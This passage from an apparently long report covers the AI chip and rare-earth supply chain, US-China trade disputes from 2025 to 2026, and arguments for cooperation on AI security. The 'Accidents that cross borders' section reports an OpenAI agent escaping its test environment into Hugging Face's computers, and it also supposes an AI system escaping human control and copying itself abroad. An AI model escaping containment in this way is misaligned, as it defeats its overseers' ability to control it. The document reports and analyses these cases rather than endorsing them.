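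One percent of Nvidia's output would still be a lot of computing power. McGuire put the largest AI data centre of late 2025 at about 275,000 H200s, and an H200 calculates about as fast as an H100. If China put a year of Huawei's all-Chinese output from 2028 in one data centre, it would be more than three times that size on paper. China could probably train models there on a scale that American companies had reached a few years earlier, though those companies would be training on a larger scale by then. It would also have much less computing power left to serve hundreds of millions of users.

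Huawei is also trying to make up for weak chips by linking more of them. It plans systems that join 8,192 chips, whereas Nvidia's standard rack joins 72. Any chip in Nvidia's rack can send data to any other at full speed. Data travelling between distant chips in Huawei's systems has to pass through shared and sometimes crowded links, so performance depends on how well programmers keep related work on nearby chips. Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to judge how well this works.

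### Chinese lithography

Chinese lithography has moved faster than some analysts expected. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reports that Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology has delivered its first five immersion deep ultraviolet machines, which put water between the lens and the wafer to print finer lines, and that chip plants are now testing them. About a month earlier, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had predicted that China would make such machines on a commercial scale in the mid-2030s. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) treats the news as embarrassing for the forecasters, and ASML's shares fell by more than 7% in a day.

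The forecast may still prove right, because it was about commercial scale. James (2026) reports in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* that China makes about five of these machines a year and ASML about 130, and that China's prototype EUV machine has yet to make a chip. One difficulty is the light source. Tom's Hardware reports in *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* that a Chinese start-up has shown one with an output of 15 watts. The light sources in ASML's production machines produce several hundred. Epoch doesn't expect SMIC to get beyond the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process this decade.

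### Does Chinese AI still rely on the West?

A 2026 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP concludes that China "could not field a competitive AI industry" without foreign help. It lists four forms of help: imported chipmaking equipment, American chips rented through data centres in third countries, imported high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and abilities that Chinese firms extract from American models. The committee is bipartisan, with a Republican chairman, and uses the findings to argue for six bills that would tighten controls. It therefore has a reason to stress both how much China depends on American technology and how easily China obtains it.

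Much of its evidence is specific, though. TSMC made nearly three million processor pieces for the Chinese company Sophgo, which passed them to Huawei. Alibaba reportedly trained its latest Qwen models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Beijing approved purchases of H200s by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which could total more than 400,000, according to reports. Wei Shaojun, a senior figure in China's semiconductor industry association, said the purpose of importing was "to catch up better".

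The committee's production figures look too low. It cites American officials who thought Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, a quarter of Epoch's later estimate. Some of the difference may come from what each counted, since many chips in Epoch's total contained Taiwanese processors and South Korean memory. The committee also writes that SMIC hasn't made advanced processors in volume, while Epoch describes SMIC's 7-nanometre process as in mass production.

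Chinese models have advanced much faster than Chinese chips. DeepSeek's R1 was one sign of this, and McGuire thinks China equals or surpasses the United States in research talent, algorithms, data and electricity. Domestic chips are also taking on more of the work, and are already good at running finished models. In June 2026 Feng reported in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that engineers had used them to refine a model after its main training, though Chinese chips still struggled with training as a whole. DeepSeek had earlier tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, with help from Huawei's engineers, but had to go back to Nvidia.

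According to The Straits Times, leading Chinese laboratories in September 2026 trained their models mostly on Nvidia chips and increasingly ran them on Chinese ones. The committee is therefore largely right about training the best models but less so about using them. If all foreign supplies had stopped that month, China would have fallen behind gradually, because it would have kept its existing models and its installed chips, which last for years.

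### The United States

The United States controls more of the supply chain than any other country, including most chip design, design software and cloud computing. Its main gaps are in manufacturing. TSMC's first plant in Arizona began volume production in late 2024, using a process about one generation behind the best in Taiwan. In March 2025 the company raised its planned spending there to $165 billion, for six chip plants, two packaging plants and a research centre. By October 2025 the plant had produced the first US-made wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell processors.

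That wafer still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, because no American plant could do TSMC's CoWoS process in volume. Amkor, an American packaging company, broke ground that month on a $7 billion site in Arizona and planned to start production in early 2028. SK Hynix plans to start packaging HBM at around the same time, at a plant in Indiana costing about $3.9 billion. Even if these plants open on time, they will use ASML's machines, Japanese chemicals and, in Indiana, memory chips from South Korea. Intel can make leading-edge processors in Arizona with its own technology, but it also buys its lithography machines from ASML.

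Rare-earth refining has further to go. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, which runs the country's main rare-earth mine, at Mountain Pass in California. It also guaranteed the company $110 a kilogram for its main magnet metals for ten years, nearly double the market price at the time. Without this taxpayer-funded guarantee, Chinese refiners could cut prices and drive the company out of business. MP Materials plans to start up a second magnet factory in 2028, which would bring its capacity to about 10,000 tonnes a year.

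Camba (2026), in *The Burn and the Choke*, lists other projects in Canada, Australia, Norway and Japan, and thinks they could significantly weaken China's position if they reach planned capacity by the early 2030s. He is generally optimistic about Western adaptation, but accepts that heavy rare earths such as dysprosium and terbium will take longer because they are hard to separate and their markets are small. Most of these projects are outside the United States. If they succeed, the United States will still depend on other countries, but it will be safer because it will rely less on China and more on its allies.

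### Europe and ASML

Only Europe can make EUV machines, but it is further from self-sufficiency than China or the United States. The machines are useful only to companies that can run a leading-edge plant. Intel has such a plant in Ireland, but no European-owned company makes processors that advanced, and none designs AI chips on Nvidia's scale. In *Transatlantic Cooperation on AI and National Security*, a paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, Calcara and Meyers (2026) find that the EU lags in most parts of AI, from data and computing power to models.

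Europe's efforts to build more chip plants have gone badly. The EU's Chips Act of 2023 aimed for 20% of the world chip market by 2030, with a planned €43 billion in public and private money. In April 2025, the EU's auditors warned that the target was out of reach, citing a European Commission forecast of 11.7%. Three months later, Intel cancelled a €30 billion plant in Magdeburg. TSMC and three European partners are spending about €10 billion on a plant in Dresden, due to open in 2027, but it will make chips for cars and factories, using manufacturing processes too old for AI chips.

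ASML gives Europe bargaining power. If the Dutch government stopped it from servicing its machines, plants in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would have trouble within months. But European companies would then lose the chips from those plants, and Washington could retaliate by withholding the light source from San Diego, so the threat is hard to use against allies. Europe doesn't fully control the chokepoint either. Calcara and Meyers report that Washington pressed the Netherlands to stop selling high-end machines to China over ASML's objections, and later tried to extend the controls to parts from the German companies Zeiss and Trumpf. Europe has meanwhile promised to buy large quantities of American AI chips, partly to avoid higher tariffs.

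### Supply clubs

A country that can't make everything may choose to depend only on countries it trusts. This is the idea behind Pax Silica, a group the United States announced in December 2025 to keep China from controlling parts of the AI supply chain. Members are supposed to combine their industrial strengths, from minerals to chips and data centres, and protect the technology from theft and diversion.

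In November 2026, officials from ten countries signed the group's San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology. The ten were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). Sweden and Greece had joined Pax Silica by April but were not among the ten, so the declaration is not a complete list of members. The signatories' combined resources include South Korean memory, Japanese chemicals, Australian minerals and Qatari helium. But the Netherlands, home to ASML, and Taiwan, home to TSMC, did not sign, and those are the two companies the signatories would find hardest to replace. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, where hereditary rulers govern, did sign, which suggests that Washington chose partners more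 for what they could supply than for their political systems.

The declaration's obligations are light. It sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, and questions who will pay for them and who will check the results. The fund would equal less than 0.2% of TSMC's planned spending in Arizona. It could pay for studies, inspections and perhaps a share of a small refinery.

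The EU as a body was outside Pax Silica in April 2026, and Calcara and Meyers couldn't fully establish why. Washington may have left it out because the EU regulates AI, or because American officials preferred to deal with national governments one at a time. Some European governments may also have chosen to stay away. The Netherlands hesitated to join an American-led project that sidelined the EU, even though Washington was trying to persuade it. European leaders also worried that the United States might drop its restrictions in a deal with China while its partners remained bound by them.

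### What each goal would cost

In 2021, Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, published the best-known estimate of what self-sufficiency in chips would cost. They calculated that if each major region made all the chips it used, the world would need at least $1 trillion in extra investment and chip prices would rise by 35% to 65%. The association's members sell a lot of chips abroad, so they benefit from a high estimate. But the true cost today is probably higher, because the calculation predates the AI boom. It also assumes that companies could reproduce all the necessary technology, and money alone can't guarantee that they could reproduce EUV.

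In 2023, the International Monetary Fund estimated that trade barriers between economic blocs could reduce world output by 0.2% to 7%, and that some countries could lose 8% to 12% of their output if the blocs also stopped sharing technology. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how easily companies would find new suppliers. These figures cover whole economies, so they are a poor guide to the cost of separating AI industries alone.

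Preparing to survive a cut-off costs much less than becoming self-sufficient, at least for materials. The United States imports so little gallium that it could store several years' supply for less than the price of one EUV machine. In February 2026 the Trump administration announced a much broader mineral stockpile, Project Vault, with about $12 billion in funding, mostly from a government loan. Camba reports that the US military has enough rare earths to sustain some defence production for several months, and that the carmakers Hyundai and Kia hold about a year's supply.

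Stockpiles don't work for everything. Liquid helium boils away within weeks, even in insulated containers. Memory goes out of date. Much of the Samsung high-bandwidth memory that Chinese firms stored in 2024 doesn't fit Huawei's best Ascend chip of 2026, so Huawei has had to use it in an older design. The stockpile still kept Huawei's production going for about two years while CXMT worked on a replacement.

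Denying a rival a monopoly usually costs more than building a stockpile and far less than making everything at home. The new supplier can be small and expensive, as long as it could grow in an emergency. MP Materials is an example. The American government's $400 million stake in it is far less than the cost of a chip plant, although the price guarantee could add substantially to the total. Refineries outside the leading countries also cost more to run, so such support may have to last for many years. China's deep ultraviolet machines could serve the same purpose for China. If they work reliably, they would make a complete Dutch ban less damaging even if they were fewer and worse than ASML's.

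## Does mutual dependence restrain states or arm them?

Neither the United States nor China can leave the AI supply chain soon, so each will keep buying from a rival that could cut it off. Some scholars think this dependence makes governments careful, because they would lose trade in a fight. Others think it gives them a way to coerce each other. In 2025 Washington and Beijing each restricted sales of things the other badly needed, so that year is a useful test of how governments behave in a trade conflict, though much weaker evidence about war.

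### The rival theories

Montesquieu wrote in 1748 that commerce naturally leads to peace. The best-known modern version of the idea came from the British writer Norman Angell, who argued shortly before 1914 that a war between industrial countries would ruin the winner too. Angell was right about the damage, but Britain and Germany went to war anyway, even though they were large trading partners.

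In *Power and interdependence*, first published in 1977, Keohane and Nye (2012) put the case more cautiously. They thought military force loses much of its usefulness between societies with many ties. But they define interdependence only as a relationship with costly effects on both sides, whether or not either benefits, and they count the nuclear standoff between Washington and Moscow as an example. They warn that conflict between countries that depend on each other "will take new forms, and may even increase".

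The most useful idea in *Power and Interdependence* is its distinction between sensitivity and vulnerability. A country's sensitivity is how fast and how badly a change abroad hurts it before its government can respond. Its vulnerability is the harm that remains after the government has done what it can, and the less vulnerable country has more bargaining power. Two countries may each import 35% of their oil and suffer equally when the price jumps, but if only one can switch to domestic energy at moderate cost, the other is far more vulnerable. In the early 1970s, Soviet purchases drove up American grain prices, so the United States was sensitive to them. The Soviet Union was more vulnerable, because its main alternative to buying the grain was to slaughter livestock, while the United States could store the grain or sell it more cheaply at home.

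Keohane and Nye also doubt that a common danger removes conflicts of interest. They argue that it could do so only if it threatened a system everyone relies on, every country were badly exposed, and there were only one solution. An AI system that escaped human control might meet the first two conditions, but it probably wouldn't meet the third, since governments could still argue about who should slow down and who should pay.

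The economist Albert Hirschman described dependence as a source of power in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). His main case was Nazi Germany, which, as American Affairs recounts, deliberately sought control over the trade of smaller and weaker states. In 1938 Germany took more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria supplied less than 2% of Germany's imports. Losing that trade would have hurt Bulgaria far more than Germany, so Germany hardly needed to make threats. Hirschman also saw that a state can use trade to prepare for a conflict, by building stocks and moving its purchases to reliable partners. Barry Eichengreen, in an essay on interest.co.nz, finds the same behaviour today in the stockpiling of rare earths and the drive for self-sufficiency in chips. Hirschman's German case fits America's dealings with small countries better than its dealings with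 China, which can do serious damage in return.

Dale Copeland's *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) focuses on future trade rather than present trade. Snyder's summary of the argument, in *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* (2015), is that dependence can lead to peace or war according to what governments expect. A state that relies on foreign oil and expects to keep getting it has good reason to stay at peace. If it expects to be cut off, it may prefer to fight while it still has fuel. Japan in 1941 is the standard example. It depended on American oil, lost it to an embargo that summer, and attacked Pearl Harbor in December.

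The political scientist Gartzke objects that Copeland's distinction between past and future trade adds little, because a state that already trades and one that will start trading if peace lasts would lose the same future income in a war. This is a fair criticism of how original the theory is, but the theory's practical advice still holds. If Chinese or American leaders expect trade to collapse by 2028, trade figures for 2026 are a poor guide to what they will do.

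Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, look at whole networks instead of pairs of countries. Companies build networks to save money, and new users tend to join whichever bank, exchange or supplier already has the most connections, so over time a few hubs come to handle most of the traffic. Farrell and Newman argue that these imbalances last because no single customer gains much by leaving a hub that everyone else still uses. Keohane and Nye had expected them to shrink as competitors filled the gaps.

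A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Governments have used SWIFT, the Belgian-based service that banks use to send payment messages, in both ways. The US Treasury obtained its records after the September 2001 attacks to trace terrorist money, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under European law and American pressure.

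To cut other countries off from a network, a state needs legal authority over companies as well as a central location. Much of the world's internet traffic passed through the United States, and American agencies could read a good deal of it. But the US government lacked the domestic institutions to order companies to cut other countries off, so it had a panopticon without a chokepoint. For chips, export controls provide that authority.

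### When a chokepoint works

Fishman sets three conditions for a usable chokepoint. One country must have a near-monopoly, its target must be unable to find a substitute quickly, and a cut-off must hurt the target much more than the country imposing it. China's medical masks did not meet the second condition in 2020. A total Dutch ban on sales of older lithography machines to China would have trouble meeting the third, since China accounts for most of ASML's revenue from those machines.

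In this invented example, Northland buys magnets from Southland and sells it AI chips. Then both stop selling. Northland has enough magnets in stock for two months, after which it loses $10 billion a month. Southland has enough chips for six months and then loses $5 billion a month. Each government will give in when its own losses reach $60 billion. New suppliers could replace the magnets after 24 months and the chips after 36.

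Northland uses up its magnets in two months and can hold out for another six. Southland can hold out for 18 months, so Northland gives in first. Each row below changes one thing about this starting position.

| Change | When Northland reaches its limit | When Southland reaches its limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 18 months |
| Northland stores 14 months of magnets | 20 months | 18 months |
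| Northland can replace the magnets in 7 months | Never | 18 months |
| Northland will bear losses of $180 billion | 20 months | 18 months |
| Southland also loses $1 billion a month in magnet sales from the first day | 8 months | 15 months |

Northland never has to give in if its first replacement arrives less than six months after its stored magnets run out. It can shorten that gap with a bigger stockpile or a faster substitute. A stockpile is usually quicker to arrange. Without a substitute, it only delays the shortage, though that may be enough if the other side is running out too.

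The row on bearing losses is about politics and is the hardest to estimate in a real dispute. Keohane and Nye point out that a weaker state often cares more about the outcome and is willing to suffer more for it, as the United States discovered in North Vietnam. Governments don't know each other's limits and may not know their own, so two governments can enter a dispute with each expecting to win.

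Now suppose Northland starts building magnet factories that will open in three years. Southland's threat is still strong, but it will be nearly worthless once the factories open. If Southland expects a serious dispute sooner or later, it has a reason to start one before then. This is Copeland's argument applied to a trade weapon. Building a substitute can make the years before the substitute is ready more dangerous.

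### From tariffs to rare earths

On 2 April 2025 Trump announced steep tariffs on most of America's trading partners. Two days later China began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. The seven include dysprosium and terbium, which keep magnets working at high temperatures in car motors and missiles. Officials examined applications one at a time and at first approved few, though there was no formal ban. Within days, American tariffs on most Chinese goods rose to 145%, and Chinese tariffs on American goods rose to 125%.

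Negotiators meeting in Geneva cut both rates sharply on 12 May, and American officials believed China had also promised to allow exports of the minerals. But carmakers still couldn't get enough magnets, and Ford stopped making its Explorer in Chicago for a week that month. The shortages threatened factories in both the United States and Europe (Ganglani, 2026, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*). In late May the United States responded by halting sales of chip-design software, jet-engine parts and other goods to China.

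Each government had now found something the other couldn't quickly replace. In London on 9 and 10 June, they agreed that China would issue rare-earth licences faster and the United States would lift its latest restrictions. American software companies resumed sales in early July. Soon afterwards, Washington reversed an April ban on the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules. Lind and Mastanduno, in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, note that the United States reportedly made these reversals in exchange for easier access to Chinese minerals. They object that controls meant to hold back a rival's army lose their purpose once negotiators start trading them away.

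The London deal fits Keohane and Nye's account fairly well. The United States was sensitive, since car production suffered within weeks, and also vulnerable, since new refineries would take years. China was vulnerable in chip design. Mutual dependence seems to have shortened the fight, though it didn't stop either side from starting it.

### October 2025

The dispute resumed in the autumn. On 29 September the United States issued its Affiliates Rule on the subsidiaries of blacklisted firms, and on 9 October China replied with a much broader set of controls. It added five more rare earths to its list, along with processing equipment, some battery materials and technical know-how. It also claimed authority over goods made abroad, so a foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to sell certain products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. Beijing said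 it would review applications case by case if the goods were for advanced chips, or for AI research with possible military uses. The rule could have applied to TSMC's factories and their equipment suppliers.

Farrell wrote that month that China was closely copying the Foreign Direct Product Rule, under which Washington claims authority over foreign-made chips produced with American technology. Washington had used the rule against Huawei and later to restrict China's access to AI chips generally. In earlier disputes Beijing had relied on unexplained delays that it could deny, as when rare-earth shipments to Japan stopped in 2010. Now it had formal regulations and officials to administer them. Farrell predicted that this bureaucracy would remain even if China withdrew the rules.

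China's licensing system let it collect information (a "panopticon") as well as restrict supply (a "chokepoint"). Applicants had to hand over extensive details about their business, and companies and governments from Europe to India objected. In 2021, the United States had similarly pressed TSMC and other chipmakers for data on their inventories and customers, hinting that it would compel them if they refused. Farrell and Newman had warned in 2019 that states under American pressure would look for ways to use networks against the United States.

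### Nexperia

Another dispute broke out in the same weeks over Nexperia, a company in the Dutch city of Nijmegen. It makes simple chips that switch and regulate current, often for a few cents each. Nexperia belonged to Wingtech, a Chinese company on the American blacklist, so the Affiliates Rule would have covered it. On 30 September the Dutch government invoked a 1952 law that let it block decisions by Nexperia's management, saying it feared that the company's Chinese chief executive would move technology and production out of Europe. A court in Amsterdam then suspended him.

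On 4 October, after the Dutch government had taken control of Nexperia's head office, China banned exports from the company's Chinese plants. Nexperia made most of its wafers in Hamburg and near Manchester but sent about 70% of its output to Dongguan, China, for packaging, so the Dutch government lost access to the finished product. Honda cut production in North America, and several European carmakers warned that they might have to do the same. Substitutes existed but couldn't arrive in time, because carmakers have to test even a five-cent part before using it.

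China began granting exemptions in November, and on 19 November the Dutch government suspended its order. The European and Chinese halves of the company kept fighting. The European side had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, and each half began looking for ways to make chips without the other. An American rule, a Dutch intervention and a Chinese export ban had split a supply chain that had worked well for years. The dependence was unequal in the way Hirschman described, since China could stop car factories across Europe and the Netherlands could do China little harm in return.

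### The Busan truce

Negotiators agreed to suspend the Affiliates Rule and the October controls at talks in Kuala Lumpur on 25 and 26 October 2025, according to Project Blue's *China to suspend rare earth export controls for one year* (2025). Trump and Xi confirmed the truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, and Trump lowered tariffs. The White House said China would end its investigations of American chip companies, according to Lowenkron's *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, probes on U.S. chip firms* (2025). The law firm Pillsbury quotes another American claim, that China would issue general licences to supply rare earths, gallium and germanium to American users.

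The truce paused China's ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States but left other export controls in place. FDD (2025), a Washington research group that favours a hard line on China, pointed out that Beijing had delayed the October rules rather than cancelled them and had kept its April licensing system. Under that system, companies that needed dysprosium still had to apply for a licence.

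Europe was in much the same position, though it hadn't started the dispute. The European Parliament's *China's rare-earth export restrictions* (2025) reports that the controls had already harmed the EU and exposed weaknesses that would be hard to fix. A truce between the two largest powers eased the pressure on other countries, but those countries had no say in when it might return.

### What happened when the suspension came due

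China's suspension was due to end on 10 November 2026. The day before, its commerce ministry extended it to 10 January 2027. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) notes that the ministry gave no other details, and that the two governments were still negotiating a lasting deal. Bessent had said in September that the wider truce would also run to 10 January.

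On 24 November China also extended its pause on the gallium, germanium and antimony ban until 27 January 2027. *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes a government researcher who called the move a sign of goodwill. The ban on sales to American military users stayed in force. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) calls the short extension "a reminder of who holds the switch" and reports that the April 2025 licensing system also stayed in force.

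That reading may be right, but negotiators may simply have thought they needed two months. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organisation, told Ganglani that the leaders might bargain up to the January deadline. Their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November didn't settle the matter. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that AI chips and export controls remained in dispute.

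### Stability or a pause for rearming?

The best evidence that mutual vulnerability has made the two governments more careful comes from that same month. Beijing expressed "strong dissatisfaction" with the American chip rules of 16 November, but on the 24th it extended its pause on the metals ban. In 2025 it had answered the Affiliates Rule within ten days by claiming authority over factories around the world. Both governments had since seen how quickly a cut-off could stop production, and neither seemed to want another. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the two American rules differed and China may still retaliate.

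The United States and China have also used the truce to prepare for the next fight, with the United States stockpiling minerals and China developing its own memory and lithography. Nuclear deterrence can last for decades because neither side can replace its cities, but a supply threat weakens as the target finds other suppliers, and using the threat encourages the target to look for them. This weakening can be slow. After the 2010 dispute, Japan took more than ten years to cut China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90% to about 60%, which still left China as its main supplier.

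Which side ends its dependence first matters more than how quickly either does so. If Camba's hopes for new refineries outside China and Epoch AI's forecast for Chinese chips both hold, China's strongest source of leverage, its control of rare earths, will weaken while America's leverage over chips is still effective. A Chinese official who believed this might want to use the rare-earth threat soon, or trade it for concessions while Washington is still willing to make them. Trading it would have fewer drawbacks for China, and so far Beijing seems closer to doing that.

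The truce has therefore produced some restraint, but probably not a stable balance. It has stopped the two governments from using their most damaging trade weapons, but each is working to make the other's weapons useless. The truce does not require either government to cooperate on anything else.

### COCOM and the allies

American chip controls weaken in the same way, because target countries steal and smuggle technology as well as developing their own, and because allies lose patience. The longest test of such controls was the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), which the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan ran from 1949 to 1994 to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. Members met regularly in Paris to agree on lists of banned goods, but COCOM had no treaty behind it, and each government enforced the lists at home.

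Lind and Mastanduno show that much technology got past the controls. By the early 1980s, about a thousand KGB agents were working to steal foreign technology, often through false companies and bribed customs officials. The US Defense Department calculated that Soviet efforts had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 years within a decade. The department wanted tighter controls, so it had a reason to see the losses as large.

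Members also undermined the lists legally by requesting exceptions, which ran into the thousands each year during the détente of the 1970s. The United States requested many itself, and as it requested more, its partners wanted more too. Washington let an American firm, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviets machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of their missiles.

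Cheating spread in a similar way. Toshiba Machine of Japan turned down Soviet requests for advanced milling machines, but changed its mind when it learned that French firms were selling similar equipment. With Kongsberg, a Norwegian state company, it supplied machines that the Soviets used to make quieter submarine propellers. American analysts discovered the result in 1987. By refusing earlier, Toshiba Machine had lost business without keeping the technology from Moscow, and a company in that position has little reason to keep refusing.

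The United States also strained relations with its allies by trying to force them to follow its policy. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States extended its sanctions to European companies supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. Margaret Thatcher, usually a close ally, said Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend". European governments told their companies to ignore the sanctions and honour their contracts.

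Lind and Mastanduno cite a leading study of the period by Philip Hanson, who concluded that the COCOM embargo "probably" slowed the Soviet military. But they think the Soviet economy did the country more damage than the embargo did. Soviet managers had to meet production quotas and gained little from trying new methods, so stolen technology often didn't spread beyond the place it first arrived. Managers at one chemical plant made the British suppliers rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified "using both hands, three times counterclockwise". Chinese companies are much better than Soviet ones were at learning from what they buy or steal.

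America's allies also have more trade to lose than they did during the Cold War. Trade with the Soviet bloc never exceeded about 10% of COCOM members' total trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Foreign companies can also respond to American rules by removing American parts from their products. After the United States restricted exports of satellite technology, its share of the world satellite market fell from 63% in 1998 to 41% in 2005.

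The comparison with COCOM fits AI chips better than EUV machines. Several countries could make good milling machines, and thousands of AI chips can be smuggled in boxes, so leaks like those to the Soviet Union are likely. An EUV machine fills several cargo planes and needs ASML's engineers to keep it running, and China isn't known to have obtained a working one. But controlling these machines depends on the Netherlands. A former Biden administration official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Dutch agreed to limit sales of chip technology to China only "under significant duress".

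## Why might rivals gain from working together on AI security?

Supporters of cooperation on AI security make four independent arguments that don't rely on trade. They argue that criminals could misuse either country's models, that an accident in one country could harm the other, that military AI could start a fight neither government wanted, and that both sides are tempted to skip precautions when they race each other.

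### Criminals and terrorists

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown flaws in software. Anthropic kept the model from the public and gave access to selected organisations so they could repair their systems before attackers got similar tools. By July the group, called Project Glasswing, had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries. It included no Chinese institutions, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) call the announcement the turning point for restarting official talks on AI.

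American officials were afraid that criminals might misuse AI. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports a concern that hackers could use Mythos and similar tools to break into the US financial system. Lawder reported for Reuters that when Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Bessent said the two governments would draw up a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state bad actors".

Rivals might gain from working together on AI security because criminals can use whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards. Banks in Shanghai and Chicago run much of the same software, so they often share the same flaws. Anthropic's restrictions protect American banks only until someone else offers a model that is just as good at finding those flaws, which could happen soon. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes the shock in Silicon Valley when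 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which showed how close Chinese open-weight models had come to the American frontier. The same problem arises in biology. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) points out that as the two countries advance, their systems become easier for others to copy, perhaps including someone who wants to design a new pathogen.

However, the attacker Chinese officials feared may well have been the American government. OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi* summarises a press report, based on unnamed sources, that Beijing feared someone could use Mythos against China. Washington has the same worry about China, and CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* questions whether the United States can pursue stability in cyberspace while hackers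 linked to the Chinese state remain active. A government that breaks into its rival's networks has a reason to keep some software flaws secret. The argument for cooperation is therefore stronger for biological weapons than for hacking, because both governments practise hacking but neither would gain from an epidemic caused by a home-made pathogen.

The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* makes a different objection, that Washington and the industry focus so much on restricting access to models that they neglect the defences of the computers under attack. Each country can strengthen its own defences without any other country's agreement. This is a good reason not to rely on access restrictions alone. But hospitals and power companies can take years to replace old software, and until then they would still benefit if fewer criminals had the best tools.

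### Accidents that cross borders

Xiao, who works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, cites a recent accident involving two countries as evidence for international cooperation. An OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, reportedly escaped during testing into computers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai then helped to contain it. The accident suggests that a test in one company can reach another company's machines. But anyone could download the Z.ai model, so no government had to cooperate with another.

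More serious accidents could spread across borders. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) mentions failures of AI systems embedded in important parts of the world economy. If such a failure stopped a Chinese refinery or a large port, factories abroad could run short of materials within weeks, much as they did in 2025. An AI system that escaped human control altogether might copy itself to computers in many countries. Experts disagree widely about how likely that is, and no accident so far has come close.

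Governments at war or in fierce competition have often accepted accidents at home, even though their own citizens would usually suffer first. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) cites an estimate that more than 15,000 people died in aviation accidents on American soil as the US military rushed to modernise its aircraft during the Second World War. A government that will take such risks with its own pilots will probably give even less weight to foreigners. Rivals that cooperate could warn each other of accidents early and share the causes so that the same accident doesn't happen twice.

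### A mistake that looks like an attack

Xiao also describes how a technical failure could become a military crisis. An AI system might give a false warning, misidentify a target or damage a foreign network by mistake. The other government could mistake this for a deliberate attack and, with little time to check, retaliate. Stafford and colleagues add that two automated systems might react to each other in ways neither side predicted, as stock-trading programs have done in sudden market crashes. AI could also be dangerous when it works well. If one country had a system that could find all of its rival's nuclear missiles, the rival might fire them in a crisis before it lost them.

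No AI system is known to have started a war, so evidence of the risk comes mainly from older machines. American and Soviet early-warning systems repeatedly reported attacks that weren't happening. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. An AI adviser that sounded confident might have made that judgement harder, or a better one might have spotted the error sooner.

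Governments may not need an agreement to keep people in charge of such decisions. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that when Biden and Xi affirmed human control over nuclear weapons in 2024, neither made a concession, because each already thought it was a good idea. Their officials negotiated only when and how to say so. But even if both governments keep humans in charge, an American officer can't tell whether a strange signal from China is a fault or an attack unless someone in China explains it and is believed. A government that had attacked could also claim a malfunction, so the explanation would need supporting evidence.

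### A race in numbers

Numbers make the argument about racing easier to judge. Suppose Northland and Southland, the invented countries from the magnet dispute, are each about to finish a powerful AI system. Each can spend another year testing its system or rush it into use. If both test, or both rush, neither gets ahead. If only one rushes, it gains a lead worth 20 points and the other loses 40, because governments usually fear falling behind more than they enjoy being in front. Each country that rushes also creates some chance of a disaster in which both countries would lose 1,000 points each.

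With a 1% chance, each rush therefore lowers each country's score by 10 points on average. The table gives the average scores for three levels of danger. For simplicity, it adds the two risks when both countries rush.

| Chance of disaster from each rush | Both test | Only one rushes | Both rush |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 each | Rusher +10, tester −50 | −20 each |
| 3% | 0 each | Rusher −10, tester −70 | −60 each |
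| 5% | 0 each | Rusher −30, tester −90 | −100 each |

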